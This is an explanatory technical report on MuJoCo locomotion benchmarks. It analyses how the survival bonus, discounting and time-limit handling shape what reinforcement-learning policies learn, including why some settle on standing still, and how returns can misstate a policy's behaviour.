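# Survival bonuses and local optima in locomotion benchmarks, and why returns can misstate what a policy does

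## How simulated walking robots are trained and scored

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward next time. Since about 2016, researchers have compared such algorithms on a small set of simulated robots that must hop, walk, run or swim. The simulations run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. A robot starts by moving at random, with no demonstrations to copy, and may learn to run after a million or more simulation steps. Readers of a paper usually see only a score and a graph of how it rose during training.

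The robots come with Gymnasium, a free software library that the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI's Gym. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes eleven MuJoCo environments, six of which are relevant to this report. Most of the others involve balancing poles or moving an arm.

### The six robots

Hopper is a torso on a single leg with three motorised joints. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Walker2d also moves in a vertical plane, but has two legs and six motorised joints. HalfCheetah, which is planar too, resembles a running cat seen from the side, with one front leg, one back leg and six motorised joints.

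Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions. Ant has four legs and eight joints and stands 75 centimetres tall. Humanoid has a torso, legs and arms, and its controller must set seventeen torques at once. Swimmer is a chain of three links with two joints, suspended in a viscous fluid, so unlike the others it cannot fall. The task for all six is to travel in one fixed direction as fast as possible.

### Steps, episodes and returns

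A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to the forces it applies at its joints. It is normally a neural network whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Hopper's policy takes in eleven readings (the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities) and outputs three torques. The readings don't include how far the robot has travelled or how much time remains.

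One round of sensing and acting is a *step*. The policy sets the torques, and the simulator runs the physics forward by a few hundredths of a second or less, then outputs new sensor readings and a reward. An *episode* is a sequence of steps that starts from a nearly fixed pose and lasts at most 1,000 steps under the default settings. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode. A Hopper that moves at a steady 2 metres per second and stays up for all 1,000 steps earns about 3 points a step, 2 for its speed and 1 for staying up, so its return is about 3,000.

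Training alternates between running the policy and changing its weights, usually a little at a time, to favour actions that led to more reward than expected. The initial weights are random, the starting pose varies slightly at random, and the algorithm discovers new behaviour through random variation in its actions. The *seed* is the number that fixes this randomness. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end in different behaviours, so researchers repeat runs with different seeds. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), whose *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* helped to establish these tasks as a common test, ran each candidate setting of their algorithms with five seeds.

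A *learning curve* plots average return against the amount of training. Duan and colleagues also summarized each curve as a single number, the average return over all training episodes, so both learning early and finishing with a high return raised an algorithm's score.

### What each task pays for

In all six tasks the reward for a step follows one formula, with some terms missing in some tasks:

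reward = forward reward + survival bonus − control cost − contact cost

The *forward reward* is a weight multiplied by the robot's forward speed during the step, so it is negative when the robot moves backwards. The *survival bonus* is a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen, so a robot that cannot yet walk can still get some reward by staying up. The *control cost* penalises large torques. It is a weight multiplied by the sum of the squared actions, where an action is the number the policy sends to a joint. The *contact cost* penalises large external forces on the body. The values below are the current (version 5) defaults from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Swimmer* pages.

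| Task | Forward weight | Survival bonus | Control weight | Contact weight | A fall ends the episode when | Step length | Length of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso height is 0.7 m or less, or torso tilt reaches 0.2 radians (about 11°) | 0.008 s | 8 s |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or torso tilt exceeds 1 radian (about 57°) | 0.008 s | 8 s |
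| HalfCheetah | 1 | none | 0.1 | none | never | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | torso height leaves 0.2–1.0 m | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| Humanoid | 1.25 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | torso height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | 0.015 s | 15 s |
| Swimmer | 1 | none | 0.0001 | none | never | 0.04 s | 40 s |

HalfCheetah and Swimmer have neither a survival bonus nor a termination rule. Their episodes run to step 1,000 regardless of the robot's posture, and a robot that stays in place earns nothing. In the other four tasks, a robot that stays in place still collects the bonus for as long as it remains within the permitted range. Humanoid's bonus equals the forward reward for moving at 4 metres per second.

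The control weights affect reward very differently from robot to robot. Ant loses 4 points a step if all eight joints push at full strength, which is four times its survival bonus. Hopper, with three joints, can lose at most 0.003 points a step.

Because the forward reward is distance divided by time, its sum over an episode depends only on how far the robot ends up from where it started. Each metre earns 125 points for Hopper and Walker2d, about 83 for Humanoid, 25 for Swimmer, and 20 for HalfCheetah and Ant. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on larger networks for these algorithms, lists reference scores for TD3, which many papers use for comparison. TD3's score of 10,574 on HalfCheetah implies at least 529 metres in 50 simulated seconds. Its 3,226 on Hopper would mean about 18 metres in 8 seconds if the robot stayed up throughout, but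 the return alone doesn't show whether it did.

The formula also doesn't reward any particular way of moving. It has no term for alternating steps, or for stability beyond the limits on height and tilt, so a metre of walking earns the same reward as a metre of any other movement within those limits. *CFG-Policy* (2026), a paper on a new way of training policies, describes the Walker2d task as generating "a stable alternating gait", which people hope to see but the reward doesn't require.

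Up to version 4, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid received the survival bonus even on the step on which they fell. A bug also held Humanoid's contact cost at zero in version 4, and Walker2d's right foot had less than half the friction of its left. Version 5 corrects all three problems, which makes the tasks slightly different, so its returns are not directly comparable with those from version 4.

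### The sum that training optimises and the sum that papers report

The return counts every reward in full. Many algorithms optimise something else, a discounted sum, in which each later reward shrinks by a *discount factor*, written γ, once per step:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 69 steps away counts for half its value, and one 460 steps away for about a hundredth. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that could go on forever, but it also makes the training objective favor near-term rewards more than a 1,000-step return does. Researchers often inherit the value of γ from existing setups. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept each simulator's default, which was 0.99 in one and 0.97 in another. At 0.97, a reward loses half its weight in 23 steps.

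*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) still defines its objective as a discounted sum of rewards, as Duan and colleagues did ten years earlier. Duan and colleagues then measured performance by the undiscounted return, which is easier to interpret and does not depend on the choice of γ. But the two sums can rank policies differently. For example, a reckless policy might earn 3 points a step for 200 steps and then fall, while a careful one earns 2 points a step for all 1,000. Their returns are 600 and 2,000, but their discounted sums at γ = 0.99 are about 260 and 200. An algorithm that compared the discounted sums from the starting pose would therefore select the reckless policy, and the learning curve would show its lower return of 600.

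### Falls and time limits

An episode can end in two ways, and older software did not distinguish between them. *Termination* happens when the robot falls or leaves the allowed range of postures. The *time limit*, also called truncation, ends the episode at a set step, usually the 1,000th, whatever the robot is doing.

The distinction matters because most algorithms learn with the help of a value estimate, a running guess at the discounted reward still to come from a given state. After an ordinary step, the algorithm corrects its guess towards

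reward received + γ × estimated value of the next state

The second term should be zero after a fall, because no further reward can follow, but it should be kept after a time limit, because the robot could have carried on. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* guide describes the common mistake of writing code that treats every ending as a fall. For example, the steady Hopper from earlier is earning 3 points a step when it reaches the time limit. At γ = 0.99 it still has about 300 points of discounted reward ahead of it, but the faulty code records zero. The policy's input doesn't include the time, so the same posture is valued at about 300 in mid-episode and zero at the end, with nothing in the input to explain the difference.

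Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between a true termination and a time limit with a racing car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish line is a true termination, the driver loses nothing by crossing it in a state that would lead to a crash a moment later. If it is only a time limit, training should favour a car that could keep racing, even if that car earns fewer points before the line.

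### Local optima

A *local optimum* is a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would score higher. For example, a simulated robot might score 1,500 by shuffling with its feet close together. Slightly longer strides or a harder push from the ankle would make it fall, and shorter strides or a weaker push would slow it down, so every small change lowers its score. A bounding run would score 4,000, but most policies halfway between shuffling and bounding fall over. An algorithm that improves its score through small changes can therefore stay at the shuffle indefinitely.

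The picture is a simplification because "near" refers to the policy's weights, and two gaits that look alike on screen may come from very different weights. Proving that a real policy is a local optimum is also hard, since a network with thousands of weights has far more near variants than anyone can try. Duan and colleagues reported that a robot early in training meets local optima such as "staying at the origin or diving forward slowly", and they were right to call them "apparent".

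Whether a policy is a local optimum depends on the objective. If the reward changes, the shuffle may stop being a local optimum, or it may become the best policy overall. For example, if the control cost is high enough, bounding no longer earns a higher return than shuffling. The discount factor also matters. It may be that no small change to a policy would raise its discounted return, even though some small change would raise its undiscounted return. So when someone describes a robot as "stuck", it helps to know which reward and discount factor they are using.

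### Where the benchmark stands now

When the Farama Foundation, which maintains these tasks, released version 5, it wrote that TD3 and SAC, two algorithms from 2018, can solve even the most complex MuJoCo problems. It also wrote that the robot models date from around 2012 and are not realistic compared with actual robots. The announcement does not define "solve" in terms of behaviour. The closest the documentation comes to a pass mark is a reward threshold, which for Hopper is a return of 3,800. Over a full episode, that corresponds to an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

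Researchers still use these tasks. *CFG-Policy*, from October 2026, tests on the version 4 HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, along with four manipulation tasks from another suite. *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation* (2026) uses the same five robots and two pole-balancing tasks, and calls MuJoCo "a standard platform". Other recent papers use the robots for purposes other than learning from scratch. *DT-JEPA* (2026) trains on D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes, with no new practice in the simulator. *Spectral Distillation* (2026) trains networks to copy a teacher policy on five of the version 5 robots. None of these four papers includes Swimmer among its locomotion tasks.

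Research on robot control has largely moved to robots that are harder to control. Kim and colleagues still include the old MuJoCo tasks, but only as a small part of more than 60 tasks in ten simulators, and their main claims concern humanoids and many-fingered hands. They also used a trained policy to make a real Unitree G1 humanoid climb stairs. *WarpSAC* (2026) uses two newer suites, MuJoCo Playground and MJLab, whose locomotion tasks include making simulated commercial robots match a commanded velocity. Researchers now use the six older robots mainly to compare algorithms, because they are familiar and take little compute to simulate, and usually report only the return in these comparisons.

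## How the survival bonus works and why it was added

Without a survival bonus, a robot that cannot yet walk may do best by falling over at once. An untrained policy sends nearly random torques to the joints, which barely move the robot forward but add to the control cost. Suppose the robot gains 0.1 points a step by drifting forward and loses 0.3 to the control and contact costs, for a net loss of 0.2 points a step. If it stays up for 100 steps, its return is −20. If a fall ends the episode after 20 steps, its return is −4, and after 5 steps only −1. The algorithm therefore adjusts the policy towards whatever made the robot fall sooner. Weaker torques would also reduce the losses, but they leave the joints limp, so the robot still falls.

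Running would earn far more than any of these, but the robot has not discovered running, and shorter episodes give it less time to do so. With a bonus of 1 point a step, each step earns 0.8 points, so 100 steps upright are worth 80 points and 5 steps are worth 4. The algorithm starts to favour staying upright well before the robot can walk.

### Two papers from 2015

John Schulman, then at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first author of two 2015 papers that used a survival bonus. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) tested a new learning algorithm on a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker. The swimmer's reward was its forward speed minus a small penalty for torque. The hopper had the same reward plus "a bonus of +1 for being in a nonterminal state", and its episodes ended when the height or angle of its torso crossed a threshold. The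 paper gives no reason for the bonus. The default bonus in the Hopper benchmark is still 1.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) gave a reason for the bonus in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They trained a biped and a quadruped to run in three dimensions. An episode lasted up to 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, but it ended early if the robot's centre of mass dropped below 0.8 metres for the biped or 0.2 metres for the quadruped. The reward for each step included a constant, 0.2 for the biped and 0.05 for the quadruped. They wrote that the constant "encourages longer episodes", because the quadratic penalties in the reward might otherwise lead to a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible. They did not report a run without the constant.

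A third task in the same paper, in which the biped started on its back and had to get up, had no such constant. Its reward consisted of a penalty that grew with the distance between the biped's head and a height of 1.5 metres, plus a penalty for torque, so almost every step had a negative reward. But the fall rule applied only to the two running tasks. The biped could not avoid the penalties by ending the episode, so the task did not need a survival bonus.

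The next table compares the 2015 bonuses with the current defaults. Its last column gives the forward speed at which the forward reward equals the bonus.

| Task | Bonus per step | Equivalent forward speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2015 | 1 | 1 m/s |
| Biped, 2015 | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| Quadruped, 2015 | 0.05 | 0.05 m/s |
| Hopper, version 5 | 1 | 1 m/s |
| Humanoid, version 5 | 5 | 4 m/s |
| Ant, version 5 | 1 | 1 m/s |

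Relative to the reward for speed, the survival bonus is now 20 times what it was in 2015 for both four-legged robots and two-legged robots in three dimensions. With the smaller bonus of 0.2, the 2015 biped still learned a fast, smooth and stable gait after 1,000 rounds of training. But it was simpler than today's Humanoid, with ten motorised joints instead of seventeen, so 0.2 might not be enough for Humanoid.

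Still, the original argument about penalties cannot explain a bonus of 5. The Farama Foundation's Humanoid page lists a limit of 0.4 for each torque. With seventeen torques and a control weight of 0.1, the control cost cannot exceed about 0.27 points a step, so a bonus of 0.3 would cover it. The page does not explain the choice of 5.

Ant is in the opposite position. If its policy picks each torque uniformly at random between the limits, the control cost averages about 1.33 points a step, which is more than the bonus of 1. An untrained Ant can therefore lose points for as long as the episode lasts. Because Ant is stable on its four legs, it can reduce this loss more easily by pushing less than by ending the episode, and an Ant that does nothing keeps the whole bonus.

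### What staying up is worth

Over N steps, a bonus of b points a step adds bN points to the return. In the discounted sum that training optimises, it adds

b + γb + γ²b + … + γᴺ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, γᴺ is about 0.00004, so the sum is almost exactly b/0.01, or 100b. A Hopper that stays up for a whole episode collects 1,000 points from the bonus alone without discounting, but only about 100 with it. For Humanoid, the figures are 5,000 and about 500.

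Most of the bonus's discounted value comes early. Hopper's bonus adds 63 discounted points over the first 100 steps, 87 over the first 200 and 99 over the first 500. A Hopper that falls at step 500 loses half of the undiscounted bonus it could have earned, but less than 1 per cent of the discounted sum, counted from the starting pose. The discounted sum is recalculated from every later step, so a robot that is standing at step 800 still has about 100b points ahead of it, as long as the algorithm does not treat the time limit as a fall.

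Hopper earns 125 points per metre, so the 100 discounted points it gets for standing still equal about 0.8 metres of travel. A Hopper that gives up its balance to lunge forward must cover at least that distance to do better. Humanoid earns about 83 points per metre and would need a lunge of about 6 metres, four times the height at which its torso starts.

The bonus can also be read as a fine. Suppose the robot falls after T steps. The discounted value of its bonuses is then

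b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γᵀ · b/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The second is a penalty of b/(1 − γ) at the moment of the fall, discounted like any other reward. In a task with no time limit and γ = 0.99, giving Hopper 1 point for every step upright therefore has the same effect as penalizing it 100 points for falling. Humanoid's equivalent penalty is 500 points. Lowering γ to 0.97 would reduce Hopper's penalty to about 33 points.

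### Why adding a constant can change the best policy

When every episode has the same length, adding a constant bonus to each step's reward doesn't change how policies rank. In HalfCheetah, for example, an extra point per step would raise every policy's return by exactly 1,000, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. When an episode ends if the robot falls, the total bonus depends on how long the policy keeps the robot from falling. The bonus then favours policies that last longer, and a large enough bonus can reverse the ranking.

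Take three policies for a planar robot like Hopper or Walker2d. One stands still until the time limit. One stumbles forward for 30 steps, earning 3 points a step before the bonus, and then falls. One walks slowly until the time limit, earning 0.5 points a step before the bonus. Their discounted sums at γ = 0.99 are:

| Policy | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 100 | 500 |
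| Stumbles, then falls | 78 | 104 | 208 |
| Walks slowly | 50 | 150 | 550 |

Without a bonus, stumbling earns a higher return than slow walking. Slow walking overtakes stumbling at a bonus of about 0.38 and is the best of the three from there on. Standing overtakes stumbling at about 1.06, but it stays 50 points behind slow walking in every column, because both last the full 1,000 steps and collect the same bonus. A larger bonus therefore can't make standing better than walking for a robot that walks without falling.

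A large bonus does its harm earlier, while the robot is still learning and its first attempts at a step look more like the stumble than the walk. Stumbling earns slightly more than standing with a bonus of 1 but less than half as much with a bonus of 5, so the larger bonus steers the algorithm away from movements that might have become a walk. The relative gain from getting past that stage is also smaller, since slow walking earns 50 per cent more than standing with a bonus of 1 and only 10 per cent more with a bonus of 5.

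Some additions to the reward never change the best policy. Schulman and colleagues' paper on advantage estimation describes a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues about one such method, called reward shaping. It gives every state of the robot a score, and on each step it adds γ times the new state's score minus the old state's score to the reward. Whatever the scores are, the best policy under the discounted sum stays the same. A survival bonus of b points per step would fit this formula only if the robot also received b/(1 − γ) points on the step in which it fell, to make up for the bonuses it would now miss. For Hopper, that would be 100 points. Adding them would defeat the purpose of the bonus, which works because a robot that falls stops collecting it.

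### Bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on the same robot

Five years after the Berkeley papers, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, compared policies trained with bonuses of 0, 1 (the default) and 5. They used the version of Walker2D that comes with PyBullet, a different physics simulator from MuJoCo. This version's reward resembles that of the MuJoCo version but adds penalties for unnecessary collisions and for joints close to their limits. The team trained the policies using the TD3 algorithm with γ = 0.99 and ran each setting with the same ten seeds.

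They then tested every policy without the bonus. Otherwise a policy from the third group could have scored close to 5,000 points by standing still, and the comparison would have measured the size of the bonus instead of how well each policy walked.

Policies trained with a bonus of 1 scored far higher than those trained with no bonus or a bonus of 5. Reda and colleagues concluded that, with no bonus, a basic walking gait was too difficult for the algorithm to discover, and the robot fell forward. With a bonus of 5, the robot learned to balance but "never steps forward".

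With the bonus set to 0, the robot fell forward. Schulman and colleagues had feared a different failure, in which penalties would make a robot end its episodes as fast as possible. Falling forward moves the body forward, so it briefly earns forward reward, and without a bonus the robot loses nothing else by ending up on the ground. In the three-policy example, too, the stumble beats slow walking when there is no bonus, even though the example contains no penalties. A survival bonus is therefore useful even in a task with negligible control costs, such as Hopper.

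The same arithmetic fits the failure at a bonus of 5. At γ = 0.99, each fall loses the walker about 500 points, and a walker that is still learning to step falls often. Reda and colleagues described the algorithm as exploiting the bonus while neglecting the other parts of the reward. That is a fair description of the behaviour, but the neglect need not be a mistake, because standing still is the better choice under that reward for a robot that falls every time it tries to step.

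The experiment covers one robot, one algorithm and three widely spaced values, so it does not show at what value between 1 and 5 the failures begin, or whether 0.2 would have worked as well as 1. Reda and colleagues plotted average scores and described each failure in a sentence, but did not count how many of the ten runs ended that way. They also warned that other algorithms might respond differently, and some researchers do remove the bonus during training. The effect of a bonus of 5 also depends on how much reward the robot can earn by moving and how easily it falls. For example, Humanoid's default bonus is 5, and Humanoid policies do learn to run.

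Reda and colleagues also tested the effect of mistakenly treating the time limit as a fall, which penalizes a robot that is still standing as much as one that has collapsed. When they corrected this, TD3's results improved significantly, most of all for Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes reach the limit most often.

In their summary they call the bonus "a critical form of reward shaping". They use "shaping" loosely to mean a reward that guides learning, since the bonus does not meet the conditions of the 1999 result. They also compare it to an inductive bias, an assumption the designer builds in to make learning easier, in this case that staying upright is a useful first step towards walking.

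### A bonus for the step on which the robot falls

A bug in the tasks' code gave robots the bonus even on the step when they fell, contradicting the documentation. The Farama Foundation's older Hopper page defined the bonus as a constant reward for being "healthy" after the step, and a fallen robot does not count as healthy. The code first matched that description in version 5, released with Gymnasium 1.0 in 2024.

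The bug had almost no direct effect on scores. Under the default settings, a fall ends the episode, so a robot could receive the extra reward only once, and a robot that reached the time limit never received it. The bug added at most 1 point to a return for Hopper, Walker2d or Ant, and 5 points for Humanoid. It also barely changed the incentive to stay up. At γ = 0.99, it reduced Hopper's effective penalty for falling from 100 points to 99.

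Even so, the Farama Foundation reported that the correction results in "faster learning", though its announcement gives no figure and refers readers to a GitHub issue for details. The effect probably comes from the start of training, when the algorithm's value estimates are close to zero. Under version 4, an ordinary step and a step that ended in a fall both earned the bonus, so the algorithm could not distinguish them until its estimates had grown. Under version 5, Hopper receives 1 point more for an ordinary step than for a fall, so the difference is present from the first update.

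CartPole, a simpler task in which a cart balances a pole, gives 1 point per step, including the step when the pole falls too far. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list an option, off by default, that removes this last point.

The extra reward still affects new research, including *CFG-Policy*. The same algorithm's learning curve may rise more slowly on the version 4 tasks than on version 5.

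### The bonus on newer robots

Papers that use the standard tasks, as *Spectral Distillation* does, include the bonus by default, whether or not they mention it. The same defaults can carry over to models of commercial robots, because version 5 lets users load their own robot into an existing task. The Farama Foundation recommends Ant as the template for four-legged robots and Humanoid for two-legged ones, and gives examples with the settings to change.

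Its examples for two four-legged robots, the ANYmal B and the Unitree Go1, set a new range of permitted heights and lower the control weight from Ant's 0.5 to 0.001 for the ANYmal and 0.05 for the Go1. Both leave the bonus at 1. In Ant, the bonus was smaller than the average penalty for random torques, but for these two robots it is many times larger. With eight random torques between −1 and 1, the average penalty would be about 0.13 points a step for the Go1 and less than 0.003 for the ANYmal. Real quadrupeds usually have twelve motors, which would raise these penalties by half but still leave them far below the bonus.

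The example for the ROBOTIS OP3, a small humanoid, sets the control and contact costs to zero to make early experiments simpler. This removes the penalties that led Schulman and colleagues to add a constant. The example keeps Humanoid's default bonus of 5 and forward weight of 1.25, and permits torso heights between 27.5 and 50 centimetres. The robot, which is about half a metre tall, therefore earns as much from the bonus by standing still as it would in forward reward by running at 4 metres per second.

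## Why learners settle on standing still

With a survival bonus, a robot learns to stay upright before it can walk, but some learners never get past standing. A *standing policy* balances in place until the time limit and collects the bonus at every timestep. A competent walker earns more, but a robot that is beginning to walk keeps falling and usually earns less than one that stands.

### How a standing policy traps a learner

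An algorithm can gradually learn to stand. A Hopper that stays up for 30 steps earns about 30 points from the bonus and one that stays up for 40 earns about 40, so every small gain in balance raises the return. Once the robot stands for all 1,000 steps, better balance adds nothing, and only forward movement can raise the return.

Suppose the policy weights of a standing Hopper then change slightly, so that the robot leans forward and swings its leg. It moves at 0.5 metres per second for 100 steps and falls, earning 100 points from the bonus and 50 for its speed, compared with 1,000 for standing. By falling, it misses the bonuses for the other 900 steps, so the algorithm moves the weights back towards standing. Another change might keep the robot moving for 120 steps, but that also earns far less than standing. The algorithm reverses each of these changes before it can lead to a stable hop.

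Duan and colleagues described staying at the origin and diving forward slowly as apparent local optima, and blamed the penalties for falling and for large torques. They did not count how many runs ended in either behaviour, and most of their tasks gave little reward for standing. Their humanoids received a bonus of 0.2 per step for at most 500 steps, so standing could bring in no more than 100 points, compared with 5,000 in today's Humanoid.

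A Hopper that shuffles forward 4 centimetres without falling earns 5 points more than one that stands still, so if a small change to the weights produces that shuffle, standing is not strictly a local optimum. The algorithm may still miss the shuffle. If most small changes make the Hopper fall and lose hundreds of points, a gain of 5 points hardly affects the average that determines the next update.

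### How long a moving robot must stay up

The calculation below uses the reward formula to estimate roughly how deep the trap is. It ignores control costs and does not come from any of the papers.

Standing for N steps with a bonus of b earns bN points. A robot that earns a forward reward of f on each step and falls after K steps earns (b + f)K. Moving therefore pays only if

K > N × b/(b + f)

At 1 metre per second, Humanoid receives a survival bonus of b = 5 and a forward reward of f = 1.25 per step, so it must stay up for more than 800 of the 1,000 steps to earn a higher return than it would by standing still throughout. For Hopper, b and f are both 1, so it must stay up for more than 500 steps.

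Discounting lowers these figures considerably. With a long time limit, the discounted value of standing is b/(1 − γ), and that of moving and then falling is (b + f)(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ). Moving pays if

γᴷ < f/(b + f)

At γ = 0.99, that takes about 160 steps for Humanoid and 69 for Hopper. The table gives the break-even points at other speeds.

| Robot | Forward speed | Steps needed without discounting | Steps needed at γ = 0.99 |
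|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.5 m/s | 667 | 109 |
| Hopper | 1 m/s | 500 | 69 |
| Hopper | 2 m/s | 333 | 40 |
| Humanoid | 0.5 m/s | 889 | 219 |
| Humanoid | 1 m/s | 800 | 160 |
| Humanoid | 2 m/s | 667 | 109 |

Discounting weakens the trap because most of the bonuses lost in a fall lie far in the future. A Humanoid that falls at step 160 loses 840 bonuses, worth 4,200 points in the return. In the discounted sum from the starting pose, they are worth only about 100 points, roughly the same as the forward reward the robot has collected by then.

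Even so, 69 steps is a hard target for an untrained policy. It takes Hopper 0.55 seconds and about 0.55 metres of travel. This distance is less than the 0.8 metres that a full episode of discounted bonuses is worth, because the robot keeps collecting the bonus while it moves. Humanoid, which has not yet learned to take a stride, needs several to travel the required 2.4 metres in 2.4 seconds.

Without discounting, the share of the episode that a walking policy must survive to match the return from standing still doesn't depend on the time limit. Humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has to stay up for 80 per cent of the episode, whether it lasts 1,000 steps or 200. A shorter limit reduces the number of steps it must survive and the return from standing still by the same proportion.

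### Three reports from random search

The clearest reports of standing come from algorithms that score each policy by its total reward over an episode, with no discounting. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) uses one of the simplest of these algorithms. Its policies are linear, so each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, with no neural network. They are also deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same torques.

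The algorithm starts with every weight at zero and picks a set of random directions in which to change the weights. For each direction, it runs one episode with the weights nudged that way and one with them nudged the opposite way. It then moves the weights towards the better policy of each pair, in proportion to the difference between the two returns.

With the default bonuses, this search produced policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues called these policies "likely local optima". They explained that the bonuses discourage policies that fall early, and that the search must try such policies before it can discover walking. They subtracted the bonus from the reward during training and restored it when they tested the finished policies.

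The way the algorithm updates its weights makes the problem worse. If one Hopper in a pair falls at step 100 and the other stands to the end, their returns differ by about 900 points. If both stay up and one shuffles 10 centimetres further, their returns differ by 12.5 points. The update therefore mostly moves the weights away from falls, and the shuffle has little effect. The algorithm also divides the differences by the overall spread of the returns, but this shrinks them all by the same factor.

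Ant has a further problem. A policy whose weights are all zero applies no torque, so the search starts with Ant already standing.

Without the bonus, the same linear policies learned to move well. The best average returns were 3,909 for Hopper, 5,146 for Ant and 11,600 for Humanoid, far more than standing could earn. In a larger test with 100 seeds, the search succeeded in about 70 per cent of runs on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded in 20 per cent.

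Two later teams had the same problem. Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020), in *ClipUp*, also searched by nudging the weights of linear policies, which had 108 weights for Walker2d and 6,409 for Humanoid. They wrote that they had "experienced the same issue" as Mania and colleagues, and removed the survival bonus for both robots. They then ran the search 30 times on each robot with each of two update rules. Both rules scored over 6,000 on Humanoid, more than a standing policy could earn even with the bonus.

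Toklu and colleagues also replaced each return with its rank among the policies in the same round. Ranking stops a few large differences from dominating the update, so a successful shuffle should count for more. But it keeps the policies in the same order, so a robot that stumbles and falls still ranks below one that stands.

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, found that Humanoid's survival bonus of 5 points per step encouraged policies that stood on the same spot until the time limit. Their policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so linear policies do not explain the standing still. Their method, NuEMT, trains on shortened versions of a task alongside the full one and transfers what it learns to the full task. They ran 20 trials per task and subtracted the bonus from each step's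 reward during training.

Zhang and colleagues tested six tasks but describe this change only for Humanoid. That fits the break-even calculation, in which Humanoid has to stay up longest before moving yields a higher return than standing still. Mania and colleagues, however, removed the bonus from all four tasks that have one.

Together, these reports cover three search methods and two kinds of policy, which is good evidence that the trap exists. They give little evidence of how common it is. Each paper describes the problem in a few sentences, and none reports how many runs ended in standing or shows what happened when the bonus was kept. The two later teams also knew of the first team's finding, so they knew what to look for.

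### Why removing the bonus does not help every algorithm

Random search learned to walk without a bonus, but Reda and colleagues' walker, which they trained with TD3, fell forward when they set the bonus to 0. Discounting may explain the difference. The next table adds undiscounted returns to the earlier comparison of standing still, stumbling for 30 steps and walking slowly:

| Policy | No bonus, undiscounted | No bonus, γ = 0.99 | Bonus of 5, undiscounted | Bonus of 5, γ = 0.99 |
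|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Stumbles, then falls | 90 | 78 | 240 | 208 |
| Walks slowly | 500 | 50 | 5,500 | 550 |

With no survival bonus, slow walking earns far more than stumbling when rewards are summed over a whole episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, stumbling earns more, and it takes a bonus to reverse that order. With a bonus of 5, standing earns about 21 times as much as stumbling in the undiscounted sum, but only 2.4 times as much in the discounted one. Random search uses the undiscounted sum and TD3 the discounted one, so the bonus is less necessary for random search and can do it more harm.

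Mania and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the bonus was probably there to help train *stochastic* policies. A stochastic policy adds randomness to its actions, so the robot never stands quite still. This could weaken the trap by making standing less reliable. If the random torques topple a standing Hopper after 200 steps on average, standing earns about 200 points instead of 1,000. Moving at 1 metre per second then matches that total once the robot can keep it up for 100 steps. The random torques also repeatedly push the robot off balance, so it has to learn to recover, perhaps by taking a step.

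The conjecture is doubtful as history, because Schulman and colleagues added their constant to offset the squared penalties in the reward. This reason overlaps a little with the conjectured one, since random actions increase the squared control cost.

*Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (2019) provides some evidence that stochastic policies need the bonus. It compared two algorithms on robots simulated in PyBullet. OpenAI-ES searches by making small changes to a policy's weights, much as Mania and colleagues did. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a stochastic policy and learns which of its random actions led to more reward.

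OpenAI-ES did poorly with PyBullet's original rewards and well with rewards redesigned to suit it. PPO did the reverse on every task except the humanoid one. The paper reports that PPO needed a large bonus, similar to the original one, to start making progress. On one task, a bonus of 0.01 and a small penalty for stalling were enough to stop OpenAI-ES robots from sliding and falling or standing still. But the redesign also changed other parts of the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

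TD3 shares features with both groups. It trains a deterministic policy, as random search does, but adds random noise to the actions during training. In Reda and colleagues' experiment, its policy walked best with a bonus of 1, so a deterministic policy alone does not make the bonus harmful. TD3 and PPO usually discount rewards and explore with random actions, while random search does neither, so these experiments can't show which difference matters more. Running random search on the discounted return, with the bonus left in place, would help separate their effects.

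### Joint-angle targets make standing easier

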